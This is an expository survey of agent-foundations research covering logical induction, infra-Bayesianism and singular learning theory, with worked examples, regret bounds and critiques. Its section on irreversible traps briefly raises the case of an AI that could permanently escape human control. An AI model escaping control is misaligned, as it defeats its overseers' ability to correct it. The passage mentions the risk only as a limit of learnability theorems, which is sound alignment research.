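Suppose the market keeps pricing these sentences at 6 cents. A trader buys a share, waits until the deductive process settles that digit, and buys another at the next low price. About one share in ten pays $1, so after 1,000 settled shares the trader has spent $60 and collected about $100. It never has more than one unsettled share, so its losses stay bounded while its profits keep growing. If the market had priced the sentences at 15 cents, a trader could sell shares instead and gain an average of about 5 cents on each. Either trader would exploit the market, and no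 polynomial-time trader can exploit a logical inductor. So for any fixed margin, the price can differ from 10 cents by more than that margin on only finitely many days.

The 10% price is temporary, since each price eventually goes to 0 or 1 when the digit becomes known. But this can take extremely long. A(4) has far too many digits to write out, so without some shortcut, a trader who bought a share in the fourth sentence could not collect in the lifetime of the universe. The theorem still holds, because it allows bad prices on any finite number of days.

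### Looking for a number like capacity

An engineer can measure the noise on a telephone line, compute the line's capacity and compare a code with it. The logical induction criterion gives only a pass or a fail. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a market's prices on finitely many days never changes whether it is a logical inductor. For example, a logical inductor would still qualify if every price on day 23 were set to zero. A critic of agent foundations asked why nobody had examined ChatGPT for logical induction, but no finite set of observations could show whether a system meets the criterion.

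The existence proof does contain a bound that applies at every finite time. The firm makes less than $1, and its profit is at least 2^(−k−b) times the profit of trader k's copy with budget b, minus $2, so that copy's profit never exceeds 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. This resembles the regret bounds of machine learning, which limit how much worse a learner does than some alternative it could have followed.

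The bound is enormous. For the hundredth trader on the list, with a budget of $1, it is about 7.6 × 10³⁰ dollars. If that trader gains 5 cents on each mispriced share, the market could sell it about 10³² such shares before reaching the bound. Different weights would lower the bound for some traders and raise it for others. But even a small bound would limit only the total loss, not how long the mistakes could continue.

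Garrabrant and colleagues also call the algorithm's running time "abysmal". They do not give a figure, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and tries out prices. If the traders deal in just 20 sentences and prices are in whole cents, there are 101²⁰, or about 10⁴⁰, possible price lists, and the algorithm may have to test each one in up to about a million worlds. On later days there are more traders and sentences, and the prices need to be more precise.

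No program can compute a general timetable for convergence. Suppose one could compute, for every sentence, a deadline after which its price must be above 99 cents if it is a theorem, and similar deadlines for 99.9 cents and so on. Someone could then find out whether any given sentence is provable by searching for a proof while watching for a missed deadline. If the sentence is a theorem, the search finds a proof. If it is not, its price settles below $1 and eventually misses a deadline. But no program can decide which sentences are provable in a theory as rich as arithmetic, so no program can compute the deadlines. Useful rates may still exist for narrower families of sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues left the trade-off between running time and speed of convergence as an open problem.

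### What no inductor can do

The existence theorem is an achievability result, since it shows that some computable method withstands every polynomial-time trader. One of the impossibility results follows from the paradoxical sentence χ. A trader with enough time to compute the market's price for χ in advance knows whether χ will be true. It can then place a fixed order, buying if χ will be true and selling if it will be false, and gain at least 50 cents. The continuity requirement does not protect the market, because the order does not depend on the posted price. The trader exploits the market by repeating this with a new sentence each time the last one is settled.

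So when the sentences can describe computations, a logical inductor cannot run in polynomial time, and no computable market can withstand every computable trader. The inductor must do more computation than the traders it withstands. The choice of polynomial time is fairly arbitrary. A short post, *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes*, states that such a market's prices on a very sparse sequence of days also withstand exponential-time traders, because by those days polynomial-time traders have had exponentially long to run.

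Another barrier is that no computable method can be coherent in the limit and also meet a condition Haim Gaifman proposed in 1964. Under this condition, a reasoner who sees more and more cases of a universal statement, without exception, should approach certainty that it is true. A logical inductor does not meet this condition. If a universal statement is true but the axioms cannot prove it, the statement's price may equal $1 on some days but converges to a value below $1, however many cases the inductor checks.

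These results limit what reasoners can do, and the first comes close to being a converse for the existence theorem, but nobody has measured the gap between the two. Shannon's achievability result and its converse meet at one number, the channel capacity. For logical induction, nobody has found the least computation an inductor needs to withstand a given class of traders, or how quickly the best inductor could learn.

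### One deductive process or all of them

An objection to the criterion grew out of a result by Alex Appel, who posts as Diffractor. Appel showed that a market that posts a logical inductor's limiting prices from the first day fails the criterion, even though those prices are the inductor's final and best estimates.

The reason is how the definition values a trader's holdings. A trader looks for very cheap sentences that the deductive process has not refuted. It could buy one share of the first at no more than $0.50, two shares of the second at no more than $0.25 each, three of the third at no more than $0.125 each, and so on. It never spends more than $2 in total. But in some world the deductive process has not ruled out, its latest purchase is worth $1 a share, so its best-case net worth grows without limit. The market therefore fails the definition, even though its probabilities are as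 good as any inductor's ever become.

One researcher replied that this was puzzling but far from damning, and had worked on a weaker criterion that accepts unchanging prices. A different worry is that a market could meet the weaker criterion too easily. If the deductive process is fixed, someone can build knowledge of what it will prove into the market, which would then not need to learn anything.

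The researcher answered by requiring one method that works for every deductive process. Under that requirement, the weaker criterion and the original accept the same methods, according to a proof found mostly by Sam Eisenstat. On this view, the 2016 paper was wrong to apply its definition to one process at a time, because logical induction is interesting only when it is universal. The existing algorithm already meets the stronger requirement, since it works for any deductive process it is given as input. Shannon similarly required communication systems to work for every possible message. The answer is good, but the researcher stated the theorem from memory and, when readers asked later, had not written up the proof.

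### Precursors, descendants and uses

Part of the method predates 2016. In defensive forecasting, which Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer introduced in 2005, a forecaster faces a gambler whose bets depend continuously on the forecast, and picks a forecast that gives the gambler no gain. Garrabrant and colleagues also cite a 2012 learning algorithm based on prediction markets. Their advance was to apply such a market to every sentence of a formal language at once, including sentences about the market's own prices. An algorithm from infra-Bayesianism, the next candidate, forms beliefs in a similar way.

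*Logical Induction* states that "Logical inductors are not intended for practical use." It compares its algorithm to Solomonoff induction, which cannot be computed but shares its basic idea with many practical methods, which consult a set of experts, reward the accurate ones and penalize the complicated ones. The paper expresses the hope that logical induction will lead to a similar family of methods for reasoning about logic. This precedent is weaker than it sounds, because practical methods can share an idea with Solomonoff induction without having come from it. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) adds that the way an inductor updates its beliefs is "not very transparent", so even someone who wanted to copy the mechanism might struggle to identify which part makes it work.

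Logical inductors have two more gaps that matter for building agents. A logical inductor cannot direct its effort toward a chosen question, such as Goldbach's conjecture. It also gives no reliable answers about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. In 1993 a mathematician could sensibly say what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false, but now that the theorem has been proved, its negation implies every statement. An agent meets the same difficulty when it considers an action that it can prove it will not take. By April 2017 Garrabrant had written a post titled "Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory".

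*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), by Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer, is the clearest descendant of logical induction and responds to this need for a theory of decisions. It replaces traders with hypotheses that recommend actions and promise rewards. A rational agent in this sense keeps testing every efficiently computable hypothesis and follows those that deliver the rewards they promise. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer prove that such agents learn to value bets on pseudorandom events, such as remote digits of π, at their average payoff. They also work out which strategies the agents can settle on when they play against each other. The paper takes both its limit on computing time and its style of proof from logical induction. Like logical induction, its theory describes behaviour in the long run.

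Other follow-up work has mostly appeared in blog posts. Appel's 2018 post "Bounded oracle induction" describes a variant whose prices are also a probability distribution over sequences of bits, as in Solomonoff induction. A wiki page, also called "Logical Induction", lists dozens of posts, including two by Demski from November 2025 titled "Market Logic". Alex Flint's "Logical induction for software engineers" (2022) includes Python code for the algorithm, which helps readers understand the construction but does not reduce the size of the search.

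The closest thing to an application is a test for language models that make forecasts. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, presented in 2025, Daniel Paleka and colleagues ask a model several logically related questions and calculate how much profit an arbitrageur could be certain of making by betting against its answers. For example, giving both the Democratic and the Republican candidate a 60% chance of winning the same election would guarantee such a profit. The researchers found that more consistent models also tended to forecast more accurately, so the score gives an indication of quality before anyone knows the outcomes.

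Unlike the logical induction criterion, this test gives a number that researchers can compute today for real systems and use to compare them. But it does not depend on the theorems of logical induction. The arbitrageur exploits a handful of forecasts made at one time, and the guaranteed profit is a Dutch book of the kind Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti described in the 1920s and 1930s. A test that used the 2016 theory would have to follow a model's probabilities as the model reasoned further, and check whether an efficient trading strategy could keep making money from them.

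## Infra-Bayesianism and guarantees when no hypothesis is correct

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of how an agent should learn and act when none of its hypotheses describes the world exactly. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, and Alex Appel set it out in 2020 in a series of posts that begins with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. Unlike logical induction, which deals with beliefs about mathematics and whose guarantees hold only eventually, infra-Bayesianism deals with decisions, and some of its theorems limit how much an agent can lose in a given number of rounds.

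### Regret and realizability

In a bandit problem, a learner faces several slot machines, and in each of T rounds it picks one and receives a reward. Its regret is the expected total reward of the best policy for that environment minus the learner's expected total reward. The best policy is chosen with knowledge of the odds, so a learner that has to explore will always have some regret. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average regret per round goes to zero. A class of environments is learnable if a single policy keeps regret growing more slowly than T in every environment in the class. For example, machines with fixed odds are learnable because the learner can mostly play the machine with the best average so far and try the others less and less often.

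These guarantees assume realizability, which means that the true environment is among the learner's hypotheses. A short calculation shows how much a Bayesian learner depends on this. Suppose its prior gives the true distribution p a weight w. The learner's overall forecast q is a weighted average of all its hypotheses, so it gives any sequence of observations at least w times the probability that p does. It follows that

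D(p‖q) ≤ log₂(1/w).

If a Bayesian learner gives the true hypothesis a prior probability w of one in a thousand, its total log loss over its whole lifetime exceeds that of the true hypothesis by less than 10 bits, so its forecasts must become accurate. If w is zero, the bound on this excess is infinite and guarantees nothing.

In *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, Brittany Gelb (2025) gives an example of a learner with no correct hypothesis. The learner assumes that a coin has a fixed bias and starts by treating every bias as equally likely. After h heads in n flips, it assigns a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) to heads on the next flip. But the flips come in runs that double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. At the end of each run, the learner assigns a probability of about 2/3 to the side that has just been coming up, which won't appear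 at all in the next run. More data never fixes this, although guessing that each flip will match the last would be wrong only once per run.

Low regret inside the class also guarantees little about behaviour outside it. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* shows this with a learner whose hypotheses are all machines with fixed odds. Action A always has a loss of 0 and action B always has a loss of 1. The learner plays B as long as its observations alternate perfectly between 0 and 1, and switches to A forever after the first exception. If the odds are fixed, the pattern soon breaks, so the learner wastes fewer than three rounds on average. In an environment that always alternates, it plays B forever. A guarantee has to exclude even contrived policies like this one.

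Kosoy argues that realizability cannot hold for an agent in the real world. The world contains the agent and other systems at least as complicated, and an agent cannot include a complete model of itself among its hypotheses. An agent with such a model could look up what it was predicted to do and then do the opposite, which would make the model wrong.

A commenter on Gelb's post questioned whether learning requires being able to simulate the truth. Suppose an unknown function returns either the size of the largest clique in a graph (a group of points that are all connected to each other) or the size of the largest group with no connections. Both are hard to compute in general, but a learner can find out which one it is by querying a single graph of n points in which every pair is connected, since the clique function returns n and the other returns 1. The reply was that such cases are rare,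 and that no class of hypotheses that people could write down and an agent could learn would include an exact description of the universe. This seems right for open-ended agents, though the example shows that complexity alone does not make learning impossible.

### Hypotheses that leave things open

Kosoy and Appel address this problem by letting a hypothesis be a convex set of probability distributions, meaning a set that contains every mixture of its members. The agent judges each policy by its expected reward under the worst distribution in the set for that policy, and picks the policy with the highest such reward.

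Suppose machine A pays $1 with probability 0.5, and the agent knows only that machine B pays $1 with probability between 0.3 and 0.8. B's odds may change from round to round, perhaps in response to what the agent does. A Bayesian agent must turn the interval into a single distribution. If it treats all values as equally likely, it expects 55 cents from B and plays it. An infra-Bayesian agent keeps the interval and plays A, because B guarantees only an expected 30 cents. Splitting its plays does not help, because playing B a fraction q of the time guarantees only 0.5 − 0.2q dollars per round on average.

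The agent can still learn that B is good. It normally has many hypotheses, each with a prior weight, and the value of a policy is

V = Σ wᵢ × (lowest expected reward under any distribution in set i).

Several hypotheses can be true at once, since one set can lie inside another. Suppose B's odds stay between 0.7 and 0.8, and the agent's hypotheses include that narrower range. An agent with low regret against every hypothesis must then eventually earn about 70 cents per round. The most favourable true hypothesis determines how much the agent is guaranteed to earn.

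Suppose the agent watches an endless sequence of bits. Every even-numbered bit is 0, and the odd-numbered bits follow no rule that any computer could work out. Before each bit, the agent may bet $1 at even odds or pass. The hypothesis "the even bits are all 0" is the set of all distributions that make this certain, whatever they imply about the odd bits. The plan with the best worst case is to bet on 0 at the even bits and pass on the rest, which guarantees $500 over 1,000 bits.

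No single distribution can express this hypothesis, because a single distribution also assigns probabilities to the odd bits. Kosoy said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that Bayesian agents have "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity", because all the hypotheses they can work with are computable. An infra-Bayesian agent needs only some aspect of the world to be simple.

The example is less damaging to Bayesian methods than it looks. Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane proved in 2011 that Solomonoff induction, itself a Bayesian method, becomes nearly certain of the even bits whatever the odd bits are. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* explains that their proof does not cover even bits that are only likely to be 0, a case they left open. For an infra-Bayesian agent, guarantees in both cases follow from low regret as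 long as the right hypothesis is in a learnable class. Kosoy proved that one broad class is learnable. It contains hypotheses with finitely many hidden states in which the agent can always get from any state to any other.

Gelb's post adds an example with an opponent. Omega knows the answers to two yes–no questions, each equally likely to be yes or no, and can predict how Bob will answer them. Omega asks one of the questions, and Bob may bet on his answer, winning $1.10 if he is right and losing $1 if he is wrong. Bob assumes that his choice of answer has no effect on whether it is correct, so the bet looks favourable. But he would get both questions right only a quarter of the time, and the rest of the time Omega can ask one he would get wrong. If Omega does so whenever it can, Bob's expected result is 0.25 × $1.10 − 0.75 × $1, a loss of 47.5 cents. An infra-Bayesian agent makes no assumption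 about how Omega chooses the question, finds that its expected result in the worst case is a loss, and declines the bet. A Bayesian who suspected Omega could also decline, but would need a specific theory of how Omega chooses.

### Updating without abandoning a plan

Sets of distributions create a problem when new evidence arrives. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions, a setup Daniel Ellsberg made famous in 1961. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the agent wins $1. If not, the agent learns that it isn't yellow and bets on red or black to win $1.

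Before the draw, planning to bet on black is safer because that plan wins on all 60 black and yellow balls, a 2/3 chance whatever the proportions are. Planning to bet on red wins on red and yellow, which might be only 30 balls. If the ball is not yellow and the agent applies Bayes' rule separately to every distribution in its set, red now has a probability of at least 1/3, while black might have a probability of 0. The agent then switches to red, even though it had planned to bet on black in this situation.

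Infra-Bayesianism avoids the switch by recording what would have happened otherwise. Its basic object is an ordinary distribution μ scaled by a number λ, plus a constant b. If f is the reward, the object's value is

λ E_μ[f] + b.

For present purposes, an infradistribution is a convex set of these objects, and its value is the lowest value among its members. When the agent makes an observation, it restricts each μ to the outcomes that remain possible and adds to b the reward it would have expected from the outcomes it has ruled out.

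If k of the 60 balls are black, the constant for the urn becomes (60 − k)/90, the expected winnings from yellow. Betting on black is then worth k/90 + (60 − k)/90, or 2/3 for every k. Betting on red is worth 30/90 + (60 − k)/90, which falls to 1/3 when k is 60, so black is still the better bet. The update rule preserves dynamic consistency, meaning that a plan that was best beforehand remains best as the agent carries it out, but it makes the agent's updated beliefs depend on its rewards as well as on the evidence.

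Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published an equivalent rule in 1993. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy described the new parts of infra-Bayesianism as the mathematical language, some work on the update rule, the combination with regret bounds, and the application to Newcomb's problem.

In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box only if it expected the agent to take that box and leave an open one containing $1,000. An agent that takes only the closed box gets $1 million, but causal decision theory, which counts only what a choice can cause, recommends taking both. Kosoy and Appel's hypothesis lets the predictor do anything, but gives the agent infinite reward if a prediction is false. The worst case therefore never includes a false prediction, so the agent plans as if the prediction will be right and takes only the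 closed box. Nothing it observes contradicts the hypothesis, because the predictor does not make mistakes.

This method requires pseudocausality, which roughly means that the outcome does not depend on what the agent would do in a situation that has no chance of occurring. Some versions of the problem in which the agent can see into both boxes violate this condition. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, an overview of Gelb's series of posts, describes a theorem that relates pseudocausality to optimal play when an agent faces such problems repeatedly.

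### How fast a robust agent can learn

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, define regret for hypotheses of this kind. A hypothesis M allows a set of outcome distributions for each action a. Let f_M(a) be the lowest expected reward in that set. The regret against M over T rounds is then

T × max f_M(a) − expected total reward,

in the worst environment that M allows. The agent has to match what the best action guarantees, which may be less than the best action would have earned with hindsight. The hindsight standard would be too demanding, because Tian and colleagues had shown in 2021 that in some robust problems it forces regret to grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

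Kosoy had earlier proved regret bounds for robust linear bandits. Each hypothesis is a list of Z numbers. For each action, these numbers determine up to W linear equations that the outcome probabilities must satisfy. An equation might, for instance, fix the average of some measurement and leave everything else open. Apart from logarithms and two geometric constants, the bound is proportional to Z²√(WT), no matter how many actions or outcomes there are. The 2025 paper replaces Z² with Z, which matches the classical theory and lowers the bound tenfold when Z is 10.

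The paper's general theory extends a quantity called the decision-estimation coefficient, in the form that Foster, Golowich and Han (2023), in *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient*, gave it. A learner should either earn close to the best possible reward or find out something that separates its hypotheses. The coefficient measures how badly it can fail at both. Let M̂ be the learner's current estimate and p the probabilities with which it chooses actions. Then

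dec(ε) = min over p, max over M, of [best reward under M − average reward under M of actions drawn from p],

where M ranges over the hypotheses that are within ε of M̂ for the actions the learner is taking. The measure of closeness is the Hellinger distance between probability distributions, squared and averaged over actions, which must not exceed ε².

For example, suppose two machines both seem to pay half the time, but one of them may pay with probability 0.5 + Δ. If the learner plays each machine half the time, the average squared distance between the two possibilities is about Δ²/4, so the learner cannot rule out values of Δ up to 2ε. Playing the worse machine half the time loses an average of Δ/2 per round, so the coefficient is about ε. After T rounds, ε is roughly 1/√T, so the total regret is about √T.

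For the robust version, Appel and Kosoy redefine distance so that an estimate is at distance zero from a hypothesis if everything the estimate allows lies inside the hypothesis's set, since the hypothesis could then have produced the estimate. They also compute the average reward from M̂, because M gives only a worst case. Finally, they replace the sharp cutoff at ε with a gradual one, so a hypothesis at twice the permitted squared distance still counts, with half the weight. They call the result the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient.

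Their algorithm chooses actions that minimize this coefficient, and its regret is at most

2T × dec(ε) + α + 2Tδ, with ε = √(β/T).

Here dec(ε) is the coefficient for the least favourable estimate, β limits the total inaccuracy of the learner's estimates, α limits how overoptimistic they are, and δ is the probability that these limits fail.

### A market of hypotheses

Like logical induction, the algorithm forms its estimates by running a prediction market. The market has one bettor for each hypothesis, and the algorithm chooses its forecast so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens next. A bettor gains wealth if its hypothesis is true and the forecast keeps falling outside the set that the hypothesis allows.

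With N hypotheses, each bettor starts with 1/(2N) of the total wealth. It can never own more than all of it, so its wealth can grow at most 2N-fold. This limits how wrong the forecasts can be relative to any true hypothesis, and gives

β = ln(2N/δ).

One more bettor, which starts with about half the wealth, keeps the market from overestimating rewards. Suppose a true hypothesis guarantees a reward of at least 0.7 from some machine, and the machine gives 0.8 while the market keeps forecasting 0.9. The forecast lies within the hypothesis's range, so the other bettors don't bet against it. The extra bettor profits whenever rewards fall short of the forecast, which keeps α to roughly √T.

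For a class of 1,000 hypotheses with dec(ε) = ε, over a million rounds with δ = 0.001, the three terms of the bound are about 7,600, 5,400 and 2,000. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent falls short of the guaranteed amount by at most about 0.015 per round on average. Logical induction has no comparably useful figure. This market has one because its list of bettors is fixed and it settles every bet immediately.

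Both theories treat beliefs as prices that no bettor can reliably beat, and Kosoy has called the connection between them tight. But Appel and Kosoy use their market to forecast the results of actions, not to price unproved statements, so it does not extend the theorems about digits of π.

### A partial converse

Appel and Kosoy also prove a lower bound, which limits how well any algorithm can do, but it is weaker than the corresponding classical result. The table compares their two bounds for coefficients that shrink at different rates as ε falls, ignoring logarithms and the estimation term.

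| Coefficient shrinks like | Regret their algorithm achieves | Regret no algorithm can beat |
|---|---|---|
| ε | T^(1/2) | theorem does not apply |
| ε^(1/2) | T^(3/4) | T^(1/2) |
| ε^(1/3) | T^(5/6) | T^(3/4) |

In the second row, after a million rounds, the algorithm's regret is on the order of 32,000 and the lower bound is on the order of 1,000. These theorems don't establish whether a better algorithm exists with regret between the two.

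The bounds do settle the coarser question of whether a problem is learnable at a power-law rate, meaning that some algorithm keeps regret below a constant times T^p for some p less than 1. Appel and Kosoy prove that no algorithm can do this if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε. If it shrinks at least as fast as some power, and the learner can keep its estimation errors growing more slowly than T, their algorithm succeeds.

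By Shannon's standard, this is the most complete result so far among the candidates. The coefficient is a property of the problem rather than of an algorithm, much as capacity is a property of a channel, and the theorem has both an achievability half and a converse. But together the two halves establish only whether power-law learning is possible, while Shannon's establish an exact rate. The coefficient is also harder to apply than capacity, because computing it requires a written list of hypotheses. In one of the paper's examples, a household robot can predict objects with ordinary probabilities but people only with sets of probabilities. Someone would have to specify those sets before applying the theorem to the robot.

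The bounds are stated in terms of rounds and don't limit computing time, so an algorithm could meet them and still be far too slow to run. Appel and Kosoy say their algorithm for decision problems with many steps is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one can match its √T growth.

### The 2026 implementation

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. An infradistribution is usually an infinite set, but only its corners can affect its lowest value. The agent stores those corners, updates them with the rule described above, and picks the policy with the highest guaranteed reward from a list of candidates. When the set contained a single distribution, the agent behaved exactly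 like a Bayesian agent on four ordinary bandit problems.

In one experiment, machine 1 paid with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and machine 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and these probabilities could change in any way between rounds. The infra-Bayesian agent always played machine 2. It can lose at most 0.3 per round compared with the better machine, whereas an agent that always plays machine 1 can lose 0.5. The classical agents that did worse had priors concentrated on one corner of the range. Aryal and colleagues note that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also have chosen machine 2.

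Another experiment compared the agents when a rare disaster was possible. One machine gave a reward with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the better machine also had a small chance of losing the agent 1,000. The Bayesian agents started with a prior probability that the world was risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent did not assign one. The table gives results for the versions of the agents that always took the action that looked best.

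| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Runs with a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoided most disasters without being given the frequency of risky worlds. In mostly safe worlds, though, its median regret was about a hundred times the Bayesian agent's, because it kept playing the machine that paid less. The Bayesian agent also failed only when its prior was badly wrong. The reported regrets imply that the disaster struck on about 1% of plays of the trapped machine. At that rate, a Bayesian agent that knew which machine was which would have been cautious if it expected more than about 4% of worlds to be risky. Designers of an infra-Bayesian agent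 don't have to choose a probability for risky worlds, but they still have to choose which possibilities to leave without probabilities.

Aryal and colleagues tested their agent on Newcomb's problem, with the prizes scaled down to $10 and $1, and varied the predictor's accuracy. With accuracy c, taking one box earns 10c on average and taking both earns 11 − 10c, so one box is better when c is above 0.55. The agent made the better choice at every accuracy tested. Causal decision theory gets this problem wrong, but the agent knew the payoffs and the accuracy in advance and had nothing to learn. Evidential decision theory, which treats a choice as evidence about the prediction, also takes one box here.

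The experiments were all small, with finite sets of outcomes and no state carried over between rounds. The agent did not use the 2025 algorithm, so the experiments do not test that algorithm's bounds. Aryal and colleagues report that their agent's regret still grows in proportion to time. The implementation shows that the update rule can run on a computer, but it does not yet give designers of larger systems a reason to work differently.

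### Mistakes that cannot be undone

A trap is an action with permanent bad consequences. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* illustrates traps with an example from Hutter. In one environment, going left on the first move leads to heaven forever and going right leads to hell. In another, the directions are reversed. An agent that goes left with probability q loses a fraction 1 − q of all possible reward in the first environment and q in the second. One of these losses is at least half, however long the agent lives, so no policy can learn both environments.

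Replacing distributions with sets does not help with traps, because an ordinary environment is a set with one member. Learnability theorems avoid the problem by considering only classes without traps. Kosoy regards traps as a separate question from realizability, which is fair, but it leaves out the cases that alignment researchers worry about most. The theorems do not cover an AI that could permanently escape human control, though a robot that can recover from every error may learn well under them. The trapped machine in the 2026 experiments was not a trap in this sense, since the agent could keep playing after a disaster.

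### Caution and good luck

An infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst only within each hypothesis. This is the reply to the common objection that an agent planning for the worst might never act, because anything might happen. For example, one hypothesis can put an upper limit on the chance of a stroke in the next minute, and an agent that learns it can plan accordingly. On this view, the agent is pessimistic only about what it cannot learn.

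*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* raises a more specific problem that comes from how good luck interacts with a worst-case standard. Suppose the earlier learner, for whom action B always incurs a loss of 1, also incurs a loss of 3 whenever it observes a 1. This time it plays B as long as the 1s appear at exactly the square-free positions, which are not divisible by any square greater than 1 and make up about 61% of all positions.

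Suppose one of the learner's hypotheses is that positions divisible by 4 or 9 always show a 0. An adversary that obeys this rule could show a 1 everywhere else and make a sensible learner lose 2.0 per round. It could also show the square-free pattern, which would make a learner following the foolish policy play B and lose about 2.8 per round. Low regret against the hypothesis therefore rules out the foolish policy, even though the hypothesis describes the pattern only approximately. This improves on classical guarantees, which might require the learner to have the exact pattern among its hypotheses.

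If the learner has no such hypothesis, the adversary can do more damage by showing a 1 every time, so that the learner loses 3 per round. The square-free pattern is then better for the learner than the worst case, and playing B during it adds nothing to the learner's regret. The post compares this to someone who has learned that a hot stove burns, but who is no longer guaranteed to avoid it after an unexpectedly sunny day.

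A defender of the theory replied that touching the stove could be exploration, which every learner needs, and that natural algorithms would do it only if it made sense under some plausible hypothesis. The critic answered that the agent in the story had already learned about the stove. The defender then looked for a stricter standard, based on policies that stay best when a little noise is added to the environment. The difficulty was that two hypotheses can both be true while no policy is best for both. The defender tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough set of hypotheses may have to touch the stove occasionally. The critic had also considered hypotheses that limit the average harm from unmodelled events, but could not find a suitable period to average over.

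Another difficulty is that infra-Bayesian physicalism, an extension of the theory, requires an agent to act as if no event had negative value. This conflicts with the common view that creating people who suffer is bad. *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* (2023) argues that the same requirement follows from infra-Bayesianism more generally, given some additional assumptions.

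### What robust reinforcement learning already had

Planning against a set of possible environments predates infra-Bayesianism. By 2005, researchers were studying robust Markov decision processes, in which an adversary picks the probabilities of moving between states from a permitted set. Tian and colleagues proved a regret bound for learning in such problems while studying two-player games, without using Kosoy and Appel's framework.

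Appel and Kosoy reply that most work in robust reinforcement learning makes narrower assumptions. That work usually assumes the permitted set is a ball around a known central model, such as a simulator, and trains the agent in that model. Their agent learns directly from an environment whose permitted sets are unknown and can have any convex shape. An efficient algorithm with √T regret exists for the two-player version, but it requires observing the opponent's moves, and an agent normally can't observe which distribution nature chose.

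Their bound also improves on Tian and colleagues' by lowering the growth in regret from T^(2/3) to T^(1/2), where T is the number of episodes, but it depends more heavily on the number of states. With 10 states and 4 actions, if we ignore constants and logarithms and put rewards on the same scale, the new bound is lower only after about 40 million episodes.

The larger gain is generality, since one coefficient now covers both bandits and multi-step problems. But Appel and Kosoy state these results for plain convex sets of distributions, which economists and statisticians had long used. The results do not use the constants or the update rule that distinguish infradistributions from such sets.

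## Singular learning theory and the learning coefficient

Singular learning theory studies Bayesian learning in models, such as neural networks, where many settings of the parameters make the same predictions. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed it since the late 1990s, using algebraic geometry. Its central number, the learning coefficient, measures a solution's effective complexity. Infra-Bayesianism studies what a learner can guarantee when all its hypotheses are wrong. Watanabe's main theorem mostly assumes that one of the hypotheses is right, but it gives an exact rate of learning.

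### Why counting parameters fails

A tiny network might multiply its input by a weight w₁ and then by a weight w₂. Only the product matters, so the weights 2 and 3 give the same function as 1 and 6. If the correct output is always 0, apart from noise, then every setting with w₁ = 0 or w₂ = 0 is optimal. These settings form two lines that cross at the origin.

A model is regular if it has a single best parameter setting and the loss curves upward in every direction around it, like a bowl. Otherwise the model is singular. The loss here is the negative log of the probability the model gives each example, averaged over the examples. Large networks have many redundancies that make them singular. For example, if the next layer gives a neuron zero weight, that neuron's incoming weights can take any value without changing the output. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and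 Bayesian Statistics*, argues that almost all models that extract hidden structure are singular.

Classical statistics measures a model's complexity by counting its parameters. In a regular model with d parameters, a Bayesian learner that has seen n examples does worse than the best parameter setting by about d/(2n) nats per example. (A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits. All logarithms below are natural.) For a network with 500,000 parameters and 50,000 images of handwritten digits, this formula gives 5 nats per image. Guessing evenly among the ten digits gives a loss of only 2.3 nats, and trained networks of this size do far better than guessing.

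### The free energy formula

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior φ(w) over parameter settings. The free energy is minus the log of the probability that the learner gives to the whole data set:

Fₙ = −log ∫ φ(w) p(X₁|w) p(X₂|w) … p(Xₙ|w) dw.

This equals the learner's total log loss if it predicts the examples one at a time and updates after each. Watanabe proved that, for large n,

Fₙ = nLₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded random term.

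Here w₀ is an optimal setting and Lₙ(w₀) is its average loss on the data. Together, the terms with λ and m are the extra code length that comes from not knowing w₀ in advance.

Both numbers come from a volume. Let V(ε) be the prior probability of all the settings whose expected loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient and m is its multiplicity. A regular model has λ = d/2 and m = 1, and a singular one can have a much smaller λ.

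The volume matters because n examples cannot reliably separate settings whose losses differ by less than about 1/n. A learner that gives the truth a prior weight w loses at most log(1/w) in total. Here no single setting has positive weight, but the nearly optimal settings together have weight V(1/n), so the learner loses about −log V(1/n). Substituting ε = 1/n into the volume formula gives the λ and m terms.

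The table compares two models, each with two parameters and a uniform prior on the square [−1, 1]². The first model's loss is bowl-shaped. The second model's loss is that of the tiny network when the correct output is 0, up to a constant factor.

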